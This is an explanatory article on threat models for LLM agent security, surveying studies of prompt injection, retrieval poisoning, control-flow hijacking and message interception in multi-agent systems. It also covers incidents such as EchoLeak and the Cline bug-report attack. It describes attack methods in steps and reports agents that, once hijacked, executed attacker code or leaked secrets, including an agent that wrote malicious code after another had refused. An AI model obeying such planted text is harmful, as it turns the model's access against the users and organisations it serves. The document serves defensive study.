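# Threat models for LLM agent security: what an attacker is assumed to see, write and know

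## What does a threat model for LLM agents have to specify?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM agent is such a model inside a program that lets it use tools and act over several steps. The program sends the model a prompt, finds in the reply which tool to use, runs that tool (a web search, say, or a command on a computer) and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the task ends. The term "agent" has no settled definition. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the working description of a system that pursues a user's goals with external tools. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent by the loop of prompts, tool calls and results.

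A multi-agent system consists of two or more LLM agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, votes or delegated tasks. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, uses interaction to distinguish them from single agents. Two agents that run on the same model therefore count separately if each can receive its own messages, while an agent that samples five answers from its model and keeps the most common is still a single agent.

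A threat model for LLM agents specifies the attacker's goal, position, read access, write access, knowledge and budget, and which parts of the system are assumed to be trustworthy. An attack's success rate means little without these details, because a 90% success rate indicates a very different danger when the attacker can rewrite the agents' messages than when the attacker can only edit a web page.

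Much of the research concerns prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to instruct it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model may comply because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed with queries that keep data out of the command. David C doubts that an equally complete fix for LLMs will ever exist.

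NIST separates direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the system's user, from indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in something the model will read. In the indirect case, the user is often the victim. In multi-agent systems, an injected instruction can also spread between agents, because one agent's output is the next agent's input.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached a stated goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much that number takes for granted. They write a threat model as $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. Here $s$ is the criterion that decides whether a response counts as a success, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests under study, and $\mathcal{C}$ covers the attacker's resources,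 information and constraints. Experimenters rarely have $s$ itself. They use a judge $J$, which may be a person, a keyword match or another model, and over $n$ trials with requests $P_i$ and responses $R_i$ they compute

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

The result estimates the probability of success under $\mathcal{M}$. If the criterion, the requests or the conditions change, the same formula estimates a different quantity.

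### Three agents that write software

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, built a programming team out of three GPT-3.5 agents. An analyst breaks the customer's request into subtasks and writes a plan. A programmer turns the plan into code. A tester examines the code and sends back a report, and the programmer revises until the tester finds no more faults or the team reaches a fixed number of rounds. The agents exchange their work through a store that all three can read.

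In that design, the tester's model simulated the tests and wrote up the predicted results without running the code. Suppose instead that the tester runs the code on a machine, the analyst can open web pages to look up how a software library works, and the agents send their work to each other directly while saving a copy of everything in the shared store. These changes make the team more useful, but they also give an attacker more places to get in.

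Security studies commonly draw such a system as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$, with a node for each agent and an arrow for each permitted direction of sending. *MESA* (2026) and *PropGuard* (2026) both do so. For the programming team, with $a$, $p$ and $t$ for analyst, programmer and tester,

$$V = \{a, p, t\}, \qquad E = \{(a,p),\ (p,t),\ (t,p)\}.$$

This is a chain with one arrow pointing back. The pattern of arrows is the system's topology. Other common topologies are the tree and the complete network, in which every agent can write to every other. *Illusion* (2026) uses a stricter definition that allows no loops in the graph. This would exclude the tester's report to the programmer unless each round had its own copy of the nodes.

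The graph shows who may write to whom but not when. *PropGuard* adds rounds. In round $t$, an active agent $i$ reads its incoming messages, updates its local state $s_i^{(t)}$ (earlier messages, memory, tool results and task details) and produces a response $r_i^{(t)}$. $M^{(t)}$ is the set of all messages between agents in that round. In the programming team, $M^{(1)}$ contains the plan, $M^{(2)}$ the code, $M^{(3)}$ the test report and $M^{(4)}$ the revised code.

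With this notation, we can describe an attacker's access by listing the quantities the attacker can see and those the attacker can set. When the analyst opens a web page, its content enters through $s_a^{(1)}$. An attacker who alters the code on its way to the tester changes $M^{(2)}$ but not the programmer's state, which still contains the original code.

### The attacker's goal

NIST sorts attackers' goals by the property they violate: integrity, availability or privacy. An integrity attack on the programming team would make it do something the attacker chose, such as deliver software with a hidden function that copies the customer's files. An availability attack, or denial of service, would make the team refuse every request or make the tester keep rejecting sound code. A privacy attack would leak the customer's confidential specification. It can also target the system's own design, as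 in *Illusion*, where the attacker wants to work out the topology. NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which a user tries to get something from the system that its owner has forbidden. In that case the customer is the attacker, which is why Yang and colleagues want a threat model to specify whom it protects as well as which property.

An attacker's success rate can differ by more than 50 percentage points depending on the goal. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), He, Lin and colleagues let an attacker read and change the messages sent to a single agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figures are out of date as a measure of danger but still useful for comparing goals. In a tree-shaped system that answered biology questions, the attacker caused a refusal in 93.7% of cases but obtained a particular wrong answer in only 40.7%. On programming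 problems in the same system, the order reversed. The attacker got a chosen extra function into the code in 90.4% of cases and caused a refusal in 83.9%. He, Lin and colleagues suggest that the other agents have less reason to object to an extra function because the requested program still works, whereas a wrong answer to a biology question contradicts what they can check. "Chosen behaviour" therefore covers goals that differ widely in difficulty.

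A threat model also has to define what counts as a successful attack. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) planted a data-stealing function in code from a team much like the one above. They defined success as the function reaching the final output and running in production, but they counted an attack as successful if the function was present in the delivered code. In the basic version of the attack, nothing calls the function, and only a later variant adds the call that makes it run. The reported rates therefore measure how often malicious code gets past the team, not how often it steals data.

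### Four positions

Yang and colleagues distinguish four places from which an attack can start. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system. A user-level attacker comes in through the ordinary user interface. A member attacker controls one or more of the participating agents. An infrastructure attacker controls a component that the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router, the shared store or the monitoring service. In the programming team the typical case of each looks like this:

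| Position | Who it might be | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | The author of a web page that the analyst opens | Nothing inside the team | The text of that page |
| User-level | The customer | The delivered code and any replies | The request and its attachments |
| Member | Whoever controls the programmer | The plan, the test reports, the programmer's instructions and memory | The code that goes to the tester |
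| Infrastructure | Whoever controls the message router | Every message that passes through the router | The same messages, including their order and destination |

The table gives typical cases because, as Yang and colleagues stress, position alone does not determine what an attacker can do. Two attackers in the same position may differ in whether they can alter messages, routing, shared memory, votes, membership, tools or delegated authority. An attacker who controls the tester and one who controls the programmer both hold a member's position, but the tester sends only reports, so the first attacker must persuade the programmer to write the malicious code. An intruder in the monitoring service may be able to read every message but not change any of them.

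Several published threat models fit more than one category. The attacker in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) acts only on the system's surroundings, as an outsider would, and has no access to messages, memory or topology. But it can also submit queries through the public interface and see the final output, as a user can. *Illusion* starts from a user-level attacker with no prior knowledge of the system, then assumes the attacker has somehow obtained the messages between agents. In *PropGuard*, the attacker affects some of the agents by tampering with their tool outputs, their memory or their system prompts, which are the standing instructions an agent receives from its developer. An outsider can plant text in a tool output, but rewriting a system prompt normally requires inside access.

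The attacker in He and colleagues' work controls no agent but intercepts messages on the links into one. Of the four positions, infrastructure fits this attacker best, although an attacker who controls the whole router has far more reach. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, instead divides attackers into external attackers, semi-trusted users and supply-chain attackers, who tamper with models or tools before the system's owner installs them. This scheme makes supply-chain tampering explicit, which Yang and colleagues' list does not, but it has no obvious category for an attacker who intercepts messages.

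An attacker's gain also depends on the authority of the agents within reach. Text that steers the tester gains the attacker far more if the tester runs code on a machine that holds the company's passwords than if it runs in a sealed environment. The attacker's position can also change during a run. Many experiments fix the agents and links at the start, but deployed systems may create agents, reroute messages and grant permissions while running. For such systems, a claim to tolerate one compromised agent in three needs a rule for what counts as an agent.

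### Reading, writing and knowing

A threat model should list read and write access separately because they help the attacker in different ways. Write access lets the attacker insert harmful text, and read access lets them see how the agents respond and revise it. The author of the web page writes once and may never learn what happened, while someone on the link to the programmer can read the plan as it arrives and adapt the next change to it.

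A threat model has to specify what form an attacker's writing can take, as well as where the attacker can write. System designers often restrict what each agent may send, so that the analyst agent produces only plans and the programmer agent only code. He et al. point out that an agent that only analyses requirements cannot put malicious code directly into the product. An attacker who controls its output has to hide the malicious aim in a requirement and rely on the programmer agent to carry it out.

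*MESA* introduces a distinction that helps in judging any experiment where the researchers themselves place text on a link. A channel's criticality is the damage that follows if hostile content passes through it. Its exposure is whether a particular attacker can get the content there. For a single link the two combine as

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{text reaches the link}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{text on the link}).$$

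An experiment that starts with the hostile text already in place measures only the second factor. If that factor is 0.9 for the link from programmer to tester, but only one attacker in a hundred could write to that link, the product of the two factors is 0.009. The analyst's web page might have a much lower second factor and still be the more pressing problem, because anyone can publish a page.

A threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows, which varies considerably between papers. *MESA* assumes an attacker who knows the topology, the agents' jobs and the kinds of task they handle, but who cannot read their memory or intermediate reasoning. In He and colleagues' paper, the attacker reads everything sent to the victim and knows the task, but does not know the topology or which models the agents use. Neither attacker is simply stronger than the other. Knowing the topology is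 also separate from having access to a model's weights, which is what "white-box" usually means, as opposed to "black-box". An attacker could have the weights of all three models in the programming team and still not know who writes to whom. *MESA* deliberately assumes that the attacker knows the topology, so that the system's safety does not depend on keeping it secret. This is the more cautious assumption, because attackers like the one in *Illusion* try to recover the topology.

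### Attempts, duration and trust

The attacker's budget includes the number of attempts. Succeeding on the first try is different from succeeding once in fifty tries, so anyone reporting a success rate has to state which of the two it counts.

Duration can mean how long the attacker keeps access or how long the effect lasts. Bowers and colleagues varied the attacker's access, allowing the attacker to alter the generated code either once or every time the programmer produced a new version. They ran each condition three times on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, a standard test set. In a team of programmer and tester, attacks with continued access succeeded in every case with all three models. Attacks with one-time access succeeded in 92.5% of cases with GPT-4.1-mini, but in only 27.4% with Mistral 7B and 24.4% with the small version of Code Llama.

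So the better programmer was easier to attack, probably because a one-time change survives only if the tester passes the first version; a rewrite discards it. The success rates were close to the shares of problems that each team solved correctly, which were 95.9%, 30.3% and 24.2%. Bowers and colleagues state the opposite condition for survival, but their figures do not fit it. An attacker with continued access gets another chance to insert the function at each rewrite.

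Duration can also mean the time between planting an attack and its taking effect, which Chu divides into four classes. The attack may take effect immediately, later in the same session, or in a later session after the agent has stored the hostile text in long-term memory. The fourth class is not bounded by sessions. A trigger hidden in the model's weights may lie dormant indefinitely, or behaviour may drift with no single harmful input to find. An attack success rate from a single session does not measure the two slowest classes, and none of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 tested them.

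Finally, a threat model has to list what the analysis trusts. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable checklist of five boundaries where trust can fail. The programming team has all five: between user and agent (the customer's request), agent and tool (the analyst's browser), agent and execution (the tester running the code), agent and agent (the plan on its way to the programmer), and the whole system and its environment (outside content in general). For each boundary, a threat model should specify whether the receiver can rely on what arrives.

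A threat model can rule out tampering with a trusted component's output and still let an attacker influence the component's judgement. Bowers and colleagues put a security-checking agent at the end of their programmer-and-tester team and assumed that any tampering took place before the code reached it. But the checker still had to read text that the attacker had written. When the planted code carried a comment with misleading examples of safe and unsafe functions, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 71.95%.

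### Two meanings of "role"

Writers on this subject use "role" for two unrelated things. An agent role is the job given to an agent, such as analyst, programmer or tester. *MAS-Shield* (2025) defines an agent as a base model paired with a functional role, and sorts the roles into workers, who do the task, and auditors, who check the others' output. At the start of each run, Dong and colleagues gave each agent its role in a written instruction that described its duties, the team and the customer's request.

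A message role is a label that identifies who wrote one piece of a model's input. OpenAI (2024) listed five in the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave: platform, developer (formerly "system"), user, assistant and tool. The application, not the model, sets the label, and the label affects which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the current version of this ordering, the Chain of Command, as the core of the Model Spec.

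When one agent writes to another, the label on its message can change while its agent role stays the same. Suppose a programmer agent sends code to a tester agent. In the programmer's own record, the code is an assistant message because the programmer's model produced it. The surrounding program then copies the code into the tester's input, where it needs a new label. "Assistant" would present the code as the tester's own earlier words, so the designer might choose "user" or "tool", which may give the text a different priority. An attacker who controls the programmer can choose the words of the code without being able to choose that label. Agent roles also usually reach the model as text, often in the system message, so the instruction that makes an agent the tester competes with everything else the tester reads.

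## What can an attacker do who can only write to content that agents read?

An external attacker can attempt an indirect prompt injection by publishing a web page, sending an email or uploading a shared document. This is the weakest of the common attacker positions and the easiest to get into.

### From a web page to a running program

Suppose the attacker wants to run a program on the machine where the tester agent checks code. The attacker publishes a page about a software library, with correct documentation and one false set-up step that fetches the attacker's program. Four things then have to go the attacker's way:

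1. The analyst opens the page while planning. This assumes that the page comes up in a search, ahead of honest pages about the same library.
2. The analyst copies the false step into the plan. This assumes that its model obeys the text, or simply believes it, and raises no alarm.
3. The programmer writes the step into the code. This assumes that the step survives the analyst's rewording and that the programmer trusts the plan. By now nothing marks the sentence as a stranger's work.
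4. The tester runs the code. This assumes that the tester's machine can reach the internet and that nobody has to approve the run.

The earlier product for a single link extends to the whole path, with each chance conditional on the step before it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{copied} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{coded} \mid \text{copied}) \times P(\text{run} \mid \text{coded}).$$

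If every factor is 0.8, the product is 0.41. An experiment that approves every action automatically removes a human check from the last factor.

A system of several agents differs most from a single agent at the third step. *SafeFlow* (2026), a defence against this kind of spread, separates "prompt-local" cases, where one agent's input reveals the link between an unsafe source and a dangerous action, from "cross-agent" cases, where the link appears only when someone pieces together the messages and tool calls. The web page is a cross-agent case because the analyst that sees the page never runs anything, and the tester runs the code without seeing the page. A filter that inspects each agent separately could let every step through.

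### Will an agent find the text?

Most experiments on indirect injection assume that the system will retrieve the attacker's text. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They studied systems that search with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system embeds the user's query $q$, compares it with every stored document and passes the few most similar to the language model. Chang and colleagues used 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million entries, and planted one document for each of 100 queries per collection. Documents that contained only the attacker's instructions never ranked in the top five.

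They then put a short prefix $x$ in front of the instructions $D$. The prefix has no job except to raise the document's similarity to the query,

$$f(x) = \text{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D)\big),$$

where $E$ is the embedding model and $\|$ joins the two texts. An automatic search found prefixes of five to ten tokens that brought the document into the top five almost every time on seven of the collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens for rates that typically exceeded 80%. The search cost as little as $0.21 per query in fees to the embedding provider.

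This attacker doesn't need access to the stored documents, but does need to know roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model is used, or a close relative of it. Although agents often reworded the question before searching, the planted email still reached the top five results in at least 98% of runs. Prefixes built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embeddings, but prefixes built with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

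The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack was less effective when the honest documents answered the query well, because the planted one has to outrank them. An attacker should therefore do better targeting an obscure library than a popular one with hundreds of good pages. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that add keyword search or re-rank the results with a second model, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. Their figures also do not carry over to public search engines, which rank pages by more than their text.

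### What the attacker can see after writing

Once an agent reads the text, much depends on its wording, and an attacker who can watch the agent can improve the wording. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, let the attacker replace the whole content of one data source, such as an email or a web page, with a text $p$. The attacker does not know the user's request, the system prompt or the model's weights, but may observe the agent's tool calls and their results. The aim is to make the agent take a chosen action $a$ at some point in a run of $T$ steps:

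$$\max_{p}\ \Pr\big[a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_T\} \mid o_t = p\big].$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent reads at step $t$, so the condition on the right includes the retrieval assumption that the agent reads the text.

The attack runs as a loop. A program plants the text, lets the agent work and classifies the outcome as success, partial success, detection or no reaction. A language model then rewrites the text using that result and all earlier attempts. The first drafts come from a collection of disguises that the team built from a public red-teaming competition. Some of these disguises imitate system messages.

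On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the loop raised the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 32.9% with the benchmark's fixed texts to 47.8% over 510 cases. GLM-5.1 was the most resistant of the four models, with a rate of 17.5%, compared with 11.6% for the fixed texts. The attacker's goal mattered as much as the model. Across the four models, the rate averaged 53.7% on banking tasks and 11.1% on office tasks, probably because the banking goals looked more like ordinary requests. All four models date from 2026, but none comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

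A second benchmark, InjecAgent, suggests roughly how much an attacker gains by watching the agent. Against Qwen3.5-27B, a plain harmful instruction never worked. Disguising the instruction worked in 24.2% of cases, and disguising it and repeatedly rewriting it worked in 66.7%. An attacker who writes a web page and never learns what visiting agents do is closer to the 24.2% case, but could still rehearse on a copy of the agent if the budget allows enough attempts.

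Chen and colleagues also examined why some planted texts succeed. In Qwen3.5-27B, successful texts received more attention in layers 31 to 47 than failed ones. Blocking attention to the planted text in those layers changed the agent's behaviour in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that the planted text and the user's request compete to influence the agent's next action.

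Defences made attacks on AgentDojo much less successful. A filter that isolates tool calls from untrusted content cut the success rate against DeepSeek to 0.4%, for optimised and fixed texts alike. Repeating the user's request after each tool call cut it to 14.9%, and marking off tool output with delimiters cut it to 18.8%. The team appears to have reused texts that it had optimised without these defences, so an attacker who optimised texts against them might do better.

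The same team tried nine goals on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fully achieved five: all three that leaked information and two of the three that involved a short-lived action, such as a network request. It did not fully achieve any of the three that involved permanent changes to files. However, Claude Code was running MiniMax-M2.1 rather than Claude, and the set-up approved every permission request automatically. The result is therefore weak evidence about Claude Code as most people use it, with Anthropic's models and a person who can refuse permission requests.

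### Tampering with one agent's tools

*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the attacker between one agent and its tools. For the programming team, the attacker could be a company that runs the documentation search the analyst uses. The company sees every search and can replace the true result $r$ with an altered version $r'$, but it cannot read the messages between agents. To stay inconspicuous, the attacker may alter at most $B$ results per task ($B = 3$ in the main experiments).

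Despite the restriction on messages, this attacker also receives the topology, the task and the target agent's role, information that a search company would not normally have. The attacker is a language model that learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) when to intervene and what to change, and it can draw on a store of earlier successful attacks.

The attacker's goal is also broader than in *IterInject*, since any failure of the task counts. On HumanEval, a chain of agents solved 65.8% of the programming problems undisturbed and 33.3% under attack. A hierarchical system, in which agents higher up direct and check the others, fell from 71.9% to 46.5%. These drops are not attack success rates, but dividing each by the undisturbed score gives a closer equivalent, a loss of about 49% of the chain's successes and 35% of the hierarchy's. An older attack that inserts fixed commands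 into tool results lowered the chain's score by only 14.7 percentage points, compared with 32.5 here.

Five detectors built on language models missed most of the altered results. Yan and colleagues did not test cryptographic signatures on tool results. Signatures would reveal changes made to a result on its way to the agent, but a dishonest search company would sign its own false results.

The three studies all describe an attacker outside the team of agents, yet the access they grant has little in common:

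| | Chen and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write | The whole content of one source | Up to three tool results of one agent | One document among many honest ones |
| Can read | The agent's visible actions and tool results | The same agent's tool requests and results | Nothing inside the system |
| Knows in advance | Neither the user's request nor the system prompt | The task, the topology and the target's agent role | The likely question and the embedding model |
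| Must compete to be read | No | No | Yes |
| Goal | One chosen action | Any failure of the task | Several, including running a program |

### How honest agents pass an attack on

Outside text can also influence which agent acts next. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work and uses the other agents' reports to choose each next step. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced control-flow hijacking, an attack on those choices. It assumes that no agent is malicious and that the attacker controls only a web page or, in a stronger version, a file on the user's device.

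The user asks the system to look at the page. The agent that reads it returns the content, which imitates an error report and recommends a fix. The orchestrator mistakes this for a real report from its own agent and tells the code-running agent to apply the fix, which launches the attacker's program. The code-running agent gets the order from the orchestrator, as in any normal task. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a component that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The programming team has no orchestrator, but its programmer also changes what it is doing when a report describes an error.

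*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends investigating an attack by tracing both the path of the content and the decisions that gave each component permission to act. Tracing only the content would show where the orchestrator read it, but not why another agent ran a program.

Triedman and colleagues attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, running on two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models. They counted an attack as successful if the system tried to run a program that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the orchestrator, while older injection texts succeeded in 0% to 1% of trials. These averages look too low for the data reported with them. For one orchestrator, the four models' rates of 73%, 100%, 73% and 60% have a mean of 76.5%, but the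 reported average is 58%.

The difference between direct requests and hijacking was largest for GPT-4o. It never ran the dangerous program when a user asked for it outright, but hijacked systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

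The attacker's write access affected these rates considerably. In the main test, the web page directed the system to a separate file. When a single page had to contain both the false error report and the program, the average rates in AutoGen fell to 19–22%.

Chang and colleagues later combined hijacking with a realistic search. They planted one email in a real employee's archive and asked ten ordinary questions about the archive's contents. With a single GPT-4o agent, the email led to the theft of secret keys in 2% to 4% of runs. In a multi-agent system using the same model, the rate was 72% to 80%, even though the code-running agent received only a request from another agent, not the email or the user's question. But the researchers also reworded the planted text for the multi-agent test, following Triedman and colleagues' template, so some of the increase may come from the wording. Both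 experiments used models from 2024, so these rates are out of date too.

### Fourteen routes into one system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared injection routes within a single system. They built six agents that process financial documents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They listed 14 routes and tried 50 injected texts on each. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

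| Route of the injection | Number of routes | Success with prompt instructions only | Success with four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the route most like the analyst's web page, succeeded most often, at 48%. The figure for messages between agents is harder to interpret because Paul and Nandy describe some of these routes as starting from a compromised agent, although their attacker controls content but no agents. If the hostile text was already in a message when those trials began, an outsider would first have to get it there. With a 43% chance of doing that and a 31% chance of success afterwards, the full path would work about 13% of the time if the two steps are independent.

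The four defences are signed messages between agents, a filter at each agent's boundary, tool permissions that depend on the agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication. The boundary filter reduced the success rate of injections through tool outputs the most, from 43% to 9.5%. Permissions alone reduced it to 34%, and the monitor to 38%. Signatures made no difference on this route because a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and an honest analyst agent that copies a planted step into the plan will still sign that plan.

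Paul and Nandy report that the defences together reduced success over all routes from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their figures by category imply about 3.2%. The experiment has more important limitations than this discrepancy. Each rate is the highest among three models from 2024, so the undefended figures overstate how often attacks would succeed against a typical system. With 50 trials per route, a rate of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The defended figures may be too low, because the attacker did not revise the texts to beat the new defences, and Paul and Nandy expect that one who did would succeed more often. The experiment also tested only one pipeline of six agents, so it cannot show whether tool outputs are the weakest point in systems with other tools and permissions.

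### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how one email could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider without any action by the user. The attack had to get past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's injection classifier. The security firm Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Field Effect found no evidence that anyone had exploited it (*Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025).

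The software developer Simon Willison (2025) attributes such leaks to combining private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A single assistant can have all three, but the programming team splits them among its agents. The analyst reads strangers' pages, while the tester has the passwords and the network connection. This split offers little protection as long as the agents pass the text along in their messages.

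By 2026, attackers were planting content to manipulate agents in the real world. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites whose hidden text tries to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. Hidden text on a website is evidence of an attempt, but not of how often attempts succeed. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers agents that did act on a planted file, named AGENTS.md, where coding agents look for instructions about a project.

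The writer can also be an established company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that, as a measure against abuse, Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions, and that it promised in December to stop. A company whose services agents use is in much the same position as the attacker in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

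Sometimes an attacker needs only an ordinary account. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used Claude Code to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. According to Willison (2026), the title of each report went into Claude Code's prompt, and Claude Code could run commands, so anyone able to file a report could try to give it instructions. In a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the researcher who publicised the weakness says he tested it only on a copy of the project.

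On 17 February 2026, someone else used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that the release also installed a separate, legitimate program on users' computers and was available for about eight hours. The AI Incident Database lists the weakness and the release as one incident. But the agent that sorted bug reports had no access to the publishing secrets, so an attacker who started with a bug report needed another way to get the token.

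A customer of a multi-agent service can try something similar through the chat window. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such an attack on a demonstration system on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The attacker was a legitimate user who talked to a supervisor agent that directed three specialist agents. The attacker first worked out how the system routed requests and what each specialist did, then phrased requests so that the supervisor passed them on unchanged. One specialist revealed the gist of its instructions, another described its tools, and one filed a fraudulent ticket for a refund.

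Unit 42 gives no success rates. It tested the system with default prompts and with Bedrock's optional safeguards off. When the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks was on, all the attacks failed, but the researchers had not designed them to get past it. The test therefore supports turning the guardrail on but does not show how well it would work against an attacker who expects it.

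## What changes when the attacker can intercept messages between agents?

An attacker who writes a web page needs an agent to find the page, accept its content and pass it on. An intercepting attacker, who can read and change messages on some links between agents but controls no agent, can skip most of these steps. In the programming team, such an attacker could rewrite the analyst's plan before it reaches the programmer. The altered plan arrives when the programmer expects one and appears to come from the analyst.

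### The Dolev–Yao attacker

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, gave cryptographers a standard model of an attacker on a network. They studied public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a user's public encryption function, but only that user can decrypt it. Their attacker can obtain any message that passes through the network and can alter, block or replay it. The attacker is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations with other users and receive messages from them, but cannot break the encryption or tamper with the directory of public encryption functions.

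Such an attacker can learn a secret without breaking any encryption. Suppose $A$ sends $B$ a secret $M$, and $B$ sends it back as confirmation:

$$A \to B:\ (A,\ E_B(M),\ B) \qquad\quad B \to A:\ (B,\ E_A(M),\ A)$$

Each message contains the sender's name, the encrypted text and the receiver's name. The attacker $Z$ intercepts the first message and replaces the sender's name with its own, producing $(Z, E_B(M), B)$. $B$ follows the protocol and answers with $E_Z(M)$, which $Z$ can decrypt. The protocol becomes safe if each user encrypts their own name together with the secret, so that $A$ sends $E_B(MA)$. Dolev and Yao proved this version secure against every attacker in their model. They also showed that adding another layer of encryption around the secret makes the protocol breakable again.

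Studies of LLM agents usually keep the Dolev-Yao attacker's ability to read and rewrite messages in transit, but change much of the rest of the model. The attacker typically controls one or a few links, is not a legitimate participant, and wants the agents to do something rather than reveal a secret. The messages travel as plain text, so the attacker has no cryptography to get around. In Dolev and Yao's model, honest users reply according to fixed rules, so a protocol is either secure or insecure. An LLM's reply to an altered message is uncertain, so researchers instead run many trials and report how often the attack succeeds.

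*AgentRFC* (2026), which covers agent protocols, stays closer to the original. Its attacker controls the whole network and can also plant instructions in tool outputs, forge or inflate an agent's declared capabilities, and pass on more delegated authority than the owner granted.

### One victim's incoming messages

He and colleagues gave their attacker much less. Their attack, Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM), uses an LLM agent outside the system that intercepts the messages addressed to one victim. At exchange $t$ it produces an instruction for the victim,

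$$I^{t} = A^{\text{ad}}\big(I^{t-1},\ M^{t}_{\text{vic}},\ G\big),$$

where $A^{\text{ad}}$ is the attacking agent, $M^{t}_{\text{vic}}$ the intercepted messages and $G$ the attacker's goal. The attacking agent judges from the new messages how well its last instruction worked, then writes a better one. It does not read the victim's replies, so it learns about them only when other agents react to them.

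The attacker cannot tamper with the other links or the agents' prompts, tools or databases, so a defender who inspects the agents' profiles or filters the user's request will find nothing wrong. This makes an AiTM attack harder to notice than a compromised agent, whose outputs the attacker controls.

He and colleagues built their test systems in AutoGen and Camel, two multi-agent conversation frameworks. They used a chain of three agents, a tree with two parents and four children, a complete network of three agents, and a network of four agents with random connections. By default, the victim was the second agent or, in the tree, one of the children. The attacker wanted the system either to refuse every request or to show a chosen behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, that behaviour was to move the answer four letters along, for example from A to E. The questions have only four options,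 so the attacker has to persuade the agents to follow a strange rule for reporting answers rather than to believe a plausible falsehood about biology.

On biology questions in AutoGen, the attacker got the shifted answer in 93.1% of cases in the chain, 51.5% in the random network, 43.9% in the complete network and 40.7% in the tree. The chain is the most vulnerable because only its first agent receives the question. The second agent learns of it from the first agent's message, which the attacker can rewrite, and the third learns of it from the second. By intercepting one link, the attacker can therefore control nearly everything the second and third agents know about the task. In the tree, three other children still discuss the real question, and the parents hear from them too.

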